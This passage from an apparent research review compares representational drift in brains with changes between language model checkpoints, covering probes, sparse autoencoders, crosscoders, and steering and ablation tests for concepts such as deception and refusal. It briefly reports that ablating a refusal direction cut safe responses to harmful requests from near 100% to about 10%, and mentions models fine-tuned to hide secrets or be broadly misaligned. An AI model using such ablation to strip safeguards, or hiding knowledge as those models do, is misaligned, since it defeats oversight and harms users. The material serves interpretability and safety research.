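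*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) cites recordings from the hippocampus of flying bats in which systematic changes in flight path seem to account for all of the apparent drift. In other experiments, controlling for behaviour made little difference. When Peters and colleagues removed the effects of position, speed, acceleration and force, drift slowed only slightly, with its time constant rising from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions. When Bauer and colleagues excluded the half of their measurements most affected by running and arousal, the overall drift barely changed. These controls cover only what the researchers measured, so unrecorded behaviour could still contribute, but behaviour seems unlikely to explain most of the drift in the mouse cortex.

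In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) found that inhibiting one type of cell upstream of hippocampal area CA1 markedly reduced drift in CA1 as mice kept visiting the same familiar virtual environments. The inhibition should not have had this effect if the drift were purely a recording artefact.

### What might cause it

Neuroscientists usually suspect that drift comes from changes in the synapses, the connections between neurons. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) summarises several versions of this idea. Noisy learning might move a circuit between equally good solutions, storing new memories might overwrite parts of old ones, or continued training might slowly make the code's activity sparser after performance has levelled off.

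Haimerl and Machens show that drift does not require synaptic change. They simulated networks in which neurons inhibit one another, kept every connection fixed and let only each neuron's excitability, its readiness to fire, vary from day to day. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, so their tuning shifts towards the inputs it used to respond to. In a network of 2,592 neurons, a decoder fitted on one day failed on later days, but one fitted across many days recovered much of the lost accuracy. The network's built-in readout kept working throughout.

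Haimerl and Machens propose telling the two causes apart by how far a neuron's tuning drifts. Changes in excitability can shift the tuning only within a limited range, because the neuron's connections stay fixed. Noisy synaptic learning changes the connections themselves, so given enough time a neuron could come to prefer any orientation.

### From brains to artificial networks

Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, compared drift in biological and artificial networks. For each recording session, they fitted a linear classifier to activity in the visual cortex of mice watching a movie, to tell the first second of the movie from the last. Classifiers from different sessions were on average 57° apart, yet each worked about as well on the other sessions' data. Rotating a classifier by the same angle in a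 random direction reduced accuracy only slightly more than switching sessions did, so most of this tolerance seems to come from the high dimensionality of the space. The tolerance fits the cosine rule for round clouds, under which a probe turned by 57° keeps 54% of its separation.

They then trained small image networks to a steady accuracy and continued training. When the only noise was the random choice of training examples, the activations barely drifted. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, they drifted much as activity in the mouse cortex does. Classifiers fitted at different times were 71° apart, and an old one had 86% of the accuracy of a new one. The network's own output weights turned by only 2.6° over five passes through the data. Two fitted classifiers can therefore differ widely in direction even when the network's own readout directions have barely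 changed.

The resemblance doesn't show that brains use something like dropout. The drift appeared almost at once and then stopped growing, so the resemblance may partly reflect which units happened to be off when Aitken and colleagues took their measurements. Language models normally run with dropout turned off, so a comparison between two deployed checkpoints wouldn't include this source of change.

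Neuroscientists fit a decoder on each day's recordings and test it on every other day's. The team can do the same with checkpoints to see whether a probe's accuracy declines gradually or drops at one particular update. It should test each concept separately, because the same neurons' responses drifted differently for gratings and movies. The rotation results are a reason to try an alignment before concluding that a concept has been lost.

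The dispute over behaviour has a close parallel in chat models. A chat model writes much of the text it then processes, so a new version that phrases its answers differently changes its own input, much as a viewer does by looking at another part of a picture. The team can remove this difference by running both models on the same transcripts, which is far easier with networks than with mice. Doing this with transcripts from each model also separates the effect of the text from that of the weights. If the old probe fails when the old model processes the new model's transcripts, the change in text is enough to explain the failure, whereas a failure when the new model processes the old model's transcripts can be explained by the change in weights alone.

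Recording is also much easier in an artificial network. Peters and colleagues could match only about half of their neurons between any two sessions, whereas the team can record every coordinate of layer 20 exactly. The activations don't drift while the weights and input stay fixed, so the main remaining noise comes from the choice of prompts.

The term "drift" applies only loosely to changes between checkpoints. In the brain, it means that neural activity changes while behaviour stays the same, whereas developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour. The reassuring results about harmless directions may therefore not hold for fine-tuning. Random changes rarely point along a given probe, but training a model to refuse more requests could push activations along the refusal direction. The mice with goggles are probably the nearest biological parallel, since the input they received determined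 the direction in which their neurons' responses changed. Training also adjusts later layers along with earlier ones, so the model can keep using information whose representation has moved, but a probe outside the model stays fixed.

The analogy to drift applies only to checkpoints, because drift is a change over time. Differences between layers of one model are more like differences in how the motor cortex and the visual cortex represent a maze at the same moment.

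## Matching features with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Probes need labels, and CKA and shape distances can miss the loss of a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help with both problems because it splits a layer's activations into thousands of candidate features without labels. The team can look for features that seem to represent deception in the old model and check whether the new model has them too. But two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points often differ in a large share of their features. So if a feature seems to disappear after an update, the new SAE may have failed to learn it even though the new model still has it.

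### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z that are almost all zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. In the TopK version,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used 65,536 entries and k = 100 for activations of a few thousand numbers.

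Each entry of z is a *feature*, which *fires* when its value is above zero. The matching column of W_dec is its *decoder vector*, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Together, the decoder vectors form the SAE's *dictionary*. If only two features fire on an input, with values 5 and 2 and decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the reconstruction without the offset b_dec is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4). Because so few features can fire at once, many of them each come to respond to one recognisable thing, and researchers label them by reading the text on which they fire most strongly.

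Older SAEs let any number of features fire but add to the loss an *L1 penalty* proportional to the sum of the values in z. The penalty drives most values to zero and makes the others smaller than they should be.

### Two ways to match features

One approach compares the features' vectors. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the total cosine similarity. They do this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and count a pair as shared if both pairings agree on it and both cosines are at least 0.7. The threshold is needed because the two pairings can agree on partners that are not very similar, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

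The other approach runs both SAEs over the same text and correlates their features' values. *Towards Universality* (2024) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each Pythia feature, it found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature across one million tokens. Unlike the cosine, correlation doesn't require shared coordinates, so it also works between separately trained models.

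Matching features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and by the correlation of their firing can give opposite results. If the old deception feature has the decoder vector (1, 0), the new one has (0, 1), and both fire on the same transcripts, their cosine similarity is 0 and their correlation is 1. If both have the decoder vector (1, 0), but the old feature fires on deception and the new one on sarcasm, their cosine similarity is 1 and their correlation is near 0.

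Even a nearly perfect cosine doesn't guarantee that an SAE feature fires when it should. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 known features, and matched each known feature to the SAE feature with the closest decoder vector. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matches never fired when the known feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. Some of these failures arise because the network stores two features in opposite directions. If the matching rule ignores the sign of the cosine, it matches the same SAE feature to both, but that SAE feature fires for only one of them.

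The encoder can also add errors. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated activations from a known dictionary and trained SAEs to recover it. In one case the decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.983 with the true ones, but the correlation between the SAE's feature values and the true values was only 0.833. Keeping the decoder fixed and optimising the feature values separately for each input, instead of computing them with the encoder, raised the correlation to 0.975, so most of the error came from the encoder.

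A low decoder cosine between features from different layers is weak evidence that they are unrelated. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, removed features from the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M and measured the effect on features in the residual stream after it. They found 38,125 strong effects, each involving an earlier residual-stream feature, an MLP feature and a later residual-stream feature. In 88% of these, neither of the first two features had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the third. High cosines were more informative, since removing an MLP feature had a strong effect on the later feature in 70% of cases where their cosine was at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% overall. In a partial test on Gemma-3-4B, a cosine threshold of 0.7 missed 54% of the strong effects.

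### Different seeds give different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. The two SAEs shared only 30% of their features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B (131,000 features per SAE), and 42% for Pythia-160M (about 33,000). When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features had clear meanings, so an unmatched feature isn't necessarily noise.

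The overlap depends on the SAE and on the matching rule. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, it fell with larger dictionaries and with more features firing at once, and rose with longer training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder vector there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. By this looser rule, features reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a threshold of 0.9 and found an overlap of 20% after training on 200 million activations. For matching by correlation, *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a value of 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds. The median between different models was 0.44, which should be compared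 with 0.77 rather than with 1.

An overlap of 40% between the old and new models' dictionaries would therefore be unremarkable if two dictionaries for the old model, trained with different seeds, overlap by 42%. This seed overlap is the equivalent of the noise floor for directions, and it has to come from SAEs with the same size, sparsity and training budget. Using one seed for both models doesn't solve the problem, since features can then match partly because they had the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, and they suspect that this explains earlier successes in matching those features between layers.

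For a single concept, overall overlap is less useful than the feature's own reappearance rate. In GPT-2, most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. Suppose the team's deception feature reappears in 95% of SAEs trained on the old model. If three independently seeded SAEs for the new model all lack it, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in 8,000 times. If the feature reappears in only half of the old model's SAEs, the same result would occur by chance one time in eight.

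Features that don't reappear still contain some reproducible information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they span similar subspaces in different SAEs, which suggests that each SAE splits the same region of activation space differently. This agreement is loose, however, because the subspaces' effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's width. Stable features seem to matter more. Masking them harmed the model's predictions much more than masking four times as many unstable features, which roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

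Choi and colleagues increased the agreement between seeds by replacing the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Agreement rose by 17.6% for decoder vectors and 35.9% for feature values, relative to the average of six SAE methods. In their synthetic tests, methods that agreed more between seeds also recovered the true features more accurately, so agreement is a useful but indirect sign of quality.

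### Massive activations

Many language models produce a few enormous values in their middle layers, often at the first token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values caused 70–99.9% of the variance to lie along the first principal component in the ten models they studied. They ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set the feature to zero. In the five most affected models, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features, on average, had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

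This happens because a TopK SAE can build one large component in many ways. To reconstruct (10, 0) exactly, it could use the vector (1, 0) with a value of 10, or the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with values of 6.25 each, whose second coordinates cancel. But removing one of the two slanted features leaves (5, ±3.75), which can badly degrade the model's output, so the feature looks important even though its direction was set by chance during training. These features make up only about 1% of the dictionary, which explains how Gerasimov and colleagues could still find that stable features matter more overall.

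A team that checks whether the old model's 50 most important features survived an update could wrongly conclude that nearly everything had changed. To prevent this, Delisle and Tan remove the first principal component before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that matched from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Massive activations also inflate explained variance, the usual measure of an SAE's quality. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. High total explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE captures deception.

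### Reusing the old dictionary

The team can avoid matching by applying the old model's SAE to the new model. McCann found that this fails between distant pretraining checkpoints, but Galichin and colleagues found that it works better across chat training. They trained SAEs on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths each, and tested them on the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added 2–3%. Most of the 7–8% total increase therefore came from the change in text rather than the change in weights.

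Which features fired changed much more. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text and selected tokens where the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9, which was 13–17% of tokens. Of the features that fired in either version on one of these tokens, only 10–50% fired in both. They call this *feature drift*, meaning fine-tuning keeps the features but changes when they fire. The low overlap is partly expected because they chose tokens where the activations differed, and because a small change can swap the features just above and below the TopK cut-off.

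In a case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, they listed the 64 features that fired more strongly on harmful than on harmless requests in the base model, then did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the decoder vectors within each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the combination built from the chat model's list reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly 100% to about 10%, as removing the real refusal direction did. Removing the one built from the base model's list left about 70% of responses safe.

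This is good evidence that directions in the base model's dictionary can control refusal in the chat model, but it doesn't show that chat training added nothing new. The better combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained. The base model has no chat template, so the two lists also came from different prompt formats, and some of the difference between them may be due to formatting.

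### One code for several models

A *crosscoder* avoids separate dictionaries by learning one set of features for several layers, checkpoints or models at once. It combines their activations on the same token into a single code and has a separate decoder for each. For an old and a new model,

f = ReLU(W_old x_old + W_new x_new + b)

x̂_old = D_old f + b_old

x̂_new = D_new f + b_new

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The original version minimises the loss

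‖x_old − x̂_old‖² + ‖x_new − x̂_new‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

where dᵢ,old and dᵢ,new are feature i's decoder vectors in the two models and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty.

Suppose the activations are (6, 8) in the old model and (0, 10) in the new one, and a single feature fires. Its encoder weights are (0.06, 0.08) for the old model and (0, 0.1) for the new one, so each model contributes 1 and f = 2. If the decoder vectors are (3, 4) and (0, 5), multiplying them by 2 reconstructs both activations with zero error. The penalty is λ × 2 × (5 + 5) = 20λ.

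Researchers use the lengths of the decoder vectors to judge whether a feature is shared. The *relative decoder norm* is

‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

It is near 0 for a feature specific to the old model, 0.5 for an equally strong feature in both, and near 1 for a feature specific to the new model. It contains no information about direction:

| Old decoder vector | New decoder vector | Relative decoder norm | Cosine |
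|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (3, 4) | (0, 5) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.90 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the third feature is shared even though its direction has turned by 90°, and the fourth is almost specific to the new model even though its direction hasn't changed.

Sharing a code also builds in part of what the team wants to test, because each feature has one value per input and so fires on the same inputs in both models. Calling a feature "shared" therefore isn't evidence that the two models use it in the same situations. The angle between the feature's two decoder vectors is more informative because training fits the vectors separately. An intervention can test whether the feature affects what each model does.

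Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, added a causal measure in a study of pretraining. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much setting each feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, as in "the dogs bark" rather than "the dogs barks". They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints to show when the feature mattered most.

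In Pythia, Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word piece "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so it mattered more early on. A feature for plural nouns for people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. They conclude that models move from specific word pieces to more abstract grammatical categories. The examples fit this, though they are a small, hand-labelled selection. The shares don't show the size of the effects, since a feature with a negligible effect at one checkpoint and none at the others still has a share of 1. Choosing only the ten most influential features per checkpoint makes such cases less likely.

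### Features that only look new

The L1 penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to the new model's activations and 0.4 to the old model's, and the penalty weight λ is 1. For each model, if the true contribution is c and the crosscoder reconstructs it as a, the loss is (c − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = c − 0.5, or at a = 0 if c is below 0.5. The contribution to the new model therefore shrinks from 3 to 2.5, and the contribution to the old model shrinks from 0.4 to 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, although the feature was present in the old model.

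In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this *complete shrinkage*. They also describe *latent decoupling*, in which a crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate feature for each model. If a shared feature has a value of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models, its L1 penalty is 2. Two separate features of the same size have a penalty of 1 each, so the total is also 2.

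To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues find the scale at which an apparently new feature best fits the old model's activations, do the same for the new model, and divide the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 is evidence that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both models. They compute the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, which reveals decoupling, and for the part it misses, which reveals shrinkage. In a comparison of Gemma-2-2B with its chat version, an L1 crosscoder found 3,176 "chat-only" features, but most failed these checks.

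A crosscoder trained with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the largest feature values across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise their size, largely avoided both problems. With this method, splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited number of values kept instead of one. Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first few tokens of the response, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the less specific half. These features included several related to refusal and one that fired when the user stated something false. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the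 gap than all its features together.

The L1 penalty creates false new features, but it also makes SAEs more consistent between seeds. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the match rate for Delisle and Tan's top 50 features from 6% to 95%. BatchTopK with the first principal component removed still seems the better choice for comparing models, but researchers should test that combination directly on crosscoders.

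Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even a BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates on new kinds of input. Suppose both models have the same deception direction, but in the new model it also activates on exaggeration. The crosscoder gives each feature a single activation value for both models, so it can't represent the feature as active in the new model and inactive in the old one. It may instead add a "new" feature to account for the difference.

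Ordinary crosscoders can also miss small changes. After narrow fine-tuning, the changed features may be rare and contribute little to the reconstruction, so the crosscoder uses nearly all its capacity for common features that the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) makes 20% of the features shared and adds a loss term that trains the other 80% to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also trains on responses written by each model, which makes the differences between the models easier to detect.

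Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have particular behaviours, such as false beliefs, hiding a secret word or broad misalignment. In each case, they found that steering with the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model could bring out or suppress the trained behaviour. Earlier crosscoders didn't find features with comparable effects, but a simpler method based on activation differences did about as well. Because the design reserves most of the dictionary for differences, it is better for finding what changed than for estimating how much stayed the same.

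### Which model makes a feature fire

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a way to recover each checkpoint's use of a shared feature. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The researchers trained crosscoders jointly on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher. Distillation changed the student's activations by only 7–12%, so crosscoder training determined the sum of the student's two encoders but left the difference between them close to its random starting value. Encoding a checkpoint's activation with only its own encoder is therefore unreliable.

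Their *swap readout* feeds the same activation h into both student encoders, which gives W_before h + W_after h = (W_before + W_after)h, so the result depends only on the sum of the encoder weights, which is well determined. They keep the teacher's input fixed and repeat the calculation with the other checkpoint, so any change in the code comes from the student. The team could do the same with a crosscoder for its old and new models to see whether the deception feature fires on different transcripts after the update.

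Yu and colleagues applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from three teachers. Over 3 million tokens, no feature fired ten or more times in one version of the student but never in the other. Between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often, which was one of the largest changes.

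A feature could fire on 1% of tokens before and after training but on entirely different ones, so stable firing rates don't rule out change. On a typical token, about one in ten active features changed. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mostly adjusts how the student uses existing features. This is convincing for these maths-focused runs but may not hold for other kinds of training, and they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on another model's solutions added features.

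They also tested whether such adjustments affect behaviour. In a separate experiment, the student's accuracy after distillation was 22.0% if it was first fine-tuned on the teacher's answers and 17.6% if it wasn't. Applying the same feature changes to a student that had skipped this fine-tuning, without changing its weights, brought its accuracy close to 22.0%, but applying them to randomly shuffled features did not.

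### How a network loses a feature

If a concept seems weaker after an update, the damage may be to the concept itself or only to the way other parts of the network use it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate these cases in a study of networks that learn one task after another. They describe each feature by a vector φᵢ, and measure how cleanly a linear readout can recover it by its *allocated capacity*:

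Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features with vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74. If training doubles the length of the second vector, the capacity of the first falls to 0.41, although the first vector hasn't changed. A feature also loses capacity if it rotates towards other features, or if it overlaps with them and becomes shorter (fading). A feature can also turn without losing any capacity. An old readout may then fail, but a newly fitted one recovers the information.

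Masip and colleagues worked out when this happens in a toy model with one linear readout w for the new task. The average change to feature i in one training step is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where η is the step size, γⱼ is w·φⱼ, Sᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j fire together on the new data, and βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the new labels. If the feature never fires on the new data, Sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and its vector stays where it is, unless weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights during training, makes it fade. The largest changes occur when a feature fires often but now predicts the opposite outcome.

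By this account, post-training on data that never activates the deception feature would be fairly safe, while training that activates it and rewards a different response would be riskier. But the toy model changes each feature's vector directly. In a real network, the same weights produce many features, so training can still move a feature that the data never activates. Masip and colleagues expect depth to make this worse, because a change in any earlier layer can disrupt the features that later layers build from that layer's output. They also used a crosscoder to trace features in an image classifier as it learned new categories, and the team could use the same method to follow its deception feature through each round of post-training.

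## Testing whether a carried-over direction still changes behaviour

A crosscoder can show that a deception feature survived an update, but the feature may no longer affect the new model's behaviour. To test this, the team has to change the new model's activations along the old direction r and see whether its behaviour changes. They can steer, which replaces an activation h with h + λr, where λ sets the strength, or ablate, which replaces h with h − r̂r̂ᵀh, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), steering with λ = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). Steering adds the same vector for every input, whereas ablation removes more when the activation has a larger component along r.

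### The transplant test

A transplant test takes a direction from one layer or model, A, and applies it in another, B. To interpret the result, we also need to know how B behaves with no intervention, with random directions of the same length (the floor), and with its own direction (the ceiling). Suppose B is a newer model that refuses 2% of harmless requests with no intervention, 4% with a random direction, 60% with A's refusal direction and 90% with its own. A's direction then raises the refusal rate by 58 percentage points, which is 66% of the 88-point increase from B's own direction.

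*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) uses this ratio to score sentiment directions carried between fine-tuned copies of one base model. It treats B's own direction as a reference rather than a strict upper bound, because a carried-over direction can work better or have the opposite effect. It also counts wins only where B's own direction has a detectable effect, because the ratio is meaningless otherwise. For example, if B's own direction raised refusals by 2 points and the carried-over one by 3, the ratio would be 150%.

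Some models barely respond to steering, so a carried-over direction's failure means little unless we know the largest effect steering can have in that model. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and steered them to mention the hint in their reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one question set but only 6 on another. In Gemma-3 4B, it had almost no effect. The effect depended mainly on which question set they applied a direction to, rather than which set they had built it from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, for example, directions built from question sets on which steering had no effect still worked on a third set.

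Other directions carry over only partly. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), directions learned on questions about colours closed 8.5% of the targeted gap in the model's behaviour on questions about materials, compared with 57% for directions learned on questions about materials.

### Controls that are hard to beat

Adding random directions of about the same length as the tested direction shows how much any push of that size disturbs the model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used the average change in activations from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to a fine-tuned one as its direction. Adding it to the base model raised the rate of caving to a cue in the prompt from 18% to 87–88%. Random directions of about the same length left the rate at 17–18%.

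But a random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything the model uses, so the tested direction can easily have a larger effect. Directions for unrelated concepts are better controls. So are random mixtures of real activations with the tested direction removed, which the study of context and memory used. The team could also apply the earlier rule that every control must have less than half the real direction's effect.

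The test also needs to cover a range of strengths, because a direction that fails at one λ might work at a larger one. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) does this and reports cases in which pushing along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tested. But too large a λ can damage the model in general. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tripling the strength lowered accuracy without ever making the model cave more often.

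As a negative control, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also ablates a direction that had failed an earlier validation test. If ablating this direction also changed behaviour, the intervention would probably be disturbing the model in some generic way.

### Sufficient and necessary directions

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablating at a single layer is usually not enough, because later layers can write the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a direction at layer 40 of an 80-layer model that could make its responses derail. Removing the direction at every layer reduced the number of derailed responses, out of 50 in each half of the data, from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. The direction therefore accounts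 for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

When a concept's direction rotates, the old direction loses its ablation effect faster than its steering effect. Let c be the cosine between the old and new directions, and suppose that only the component along the new one matters. Steering with the old direction then moves that component by a fraction c of the full amount, but ablating the old direction removes only c² of it. At a cosine of 0.5, steering keeps half its strength, and doubling λ makes up for the loss. Ablation removes only a quarter of the component and can't be scaled up in the same way. This may partly explain why, in the study by Du and colleagues, the base model's refusal direction could still make a fine-tuned model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it did almost nothing.

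### Readable but not used

A probe finds whatever separates two sets of activations, whether or not later layers use it. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues found no relation across the four types of hint between how well a probe could detect that the model mentioned a hint and how well steering worked. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a direction that separated repeated names from new ones in a small model that was doing worse than chance. Removing the direction made the model's performance even worse, though it should have helped if the direction had caused the errors.

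Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, most of what the probe reads may not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe with an AUC of 0.98 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer wrongly. Removing the whole direction at layer 20 changed 18% of the model's true/false answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder to remove 16 features at a time:

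| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 7% |
| Close to the probe's direction and influential on the output | 12% |
| Random | 1% |

Ablating the first set changed fewer answers than ablating the second, but it moved the probe's score about three times as far. A frozen probe could therefore keep a high AUC after an update by relying on features that don't affect the model's answers. Most of the changed answers went from "true" to "false" and accuracy fell, so the ablation did not make the model honest. The study covers one model and one layer.

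Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between truth directions specific to one domain and a direction that worked across domains. They added each direction to the output of layer 15 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. On average, the domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 and the general one lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively.

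They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, general directions would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. But this is weak evidence that general truth directions can't steer. The test used only factual questions, which favours the factual directions over a general direction that also contains variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one. Steering also had only small effects, mostly on the model's confidence.

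In a 2026 online forum post, an independent researcher argued that a safety probe should also have to pass an ablation test. They looked for refusal and sycophancy directions in four model families, using both difference of means and logistic regression. Steering worked in every case, but ablation often didn't. In Gemma-2, ablating the difference-of-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points instead of lowering it, while ablating the logistic regression direction worked. For sycophancy in Llama-3, ablating the difference-of-means direction worked, but ablating the logistic regression direction had no effect. In Mistral, neither direction was reliable, although the difference-of-means probe had also failed at detection, with an AUC of 0.49.

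The proposed explanation is that the direction includes something that accompanies the behaviour without causing it. Suppose the first coordinate causes refusal, the second encodes formality, and the difference of means is (1, 3) because the harmful requests were also more formal. Adding twice this vector raises the refusal coordinate by 2, so steering works. But if a harmful request is informal, with activation (1, 0), ablating the direction gives (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of the refusal signal. The problem arises only when formality and refusal don't occur together, since ablation would remove both from an activation of (1, 3).

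Removing the largest source of variation within each class before computing the direction changed the Gemma-2 result from +3 points to −17. A rule for choosing between the original and corrected directions picked one that could remove the behaviour in 17 of 22 tests and flagged the other five. But the researcher set the rule's threshold using the same data, so its success rate on new models and concepts is unknown.

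### Backup copies

Ablating one direction can also make a concept look unnecessary when the model needs it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe uses only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a newly fitted probe can still read y perfectly. The behaviour collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second, but the ablation doesn't test whether the model needs y in either case, because one copy remains.

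Jiang found the same pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones: after ablation, refitted probes recovered nearly all their accuracy. Jiang therefore removed one probe direction after another, refitting each time, and compared the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random subspace of the same size. In Pythia-160M, ablating any single direction lowered accuracy on the odd-or-even task by at most 3.6 percentage points. Removing 256 probe directions eliminated 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for 256 random ones.

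These are strong reasons to refit a probe after every ablation, but the removal was usually incomplete in the pretrained models, and results varied widely between training runs. Removing 256 of 768 dimensions is also a broad intervention. The objection applies more to some directions than to others. In the example, the difference of means is proportional to (1, 1), and ablating it removes both copies. Ablating a difference of means always makes the two class means equal on the data used to compute it, so a refitted logistic probe can do no better there than give every input the same score. This guarantee doesn't extend to new prompts or to other tokens and layers, so the team should refit the probe in those cases.

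### When the layer moves too

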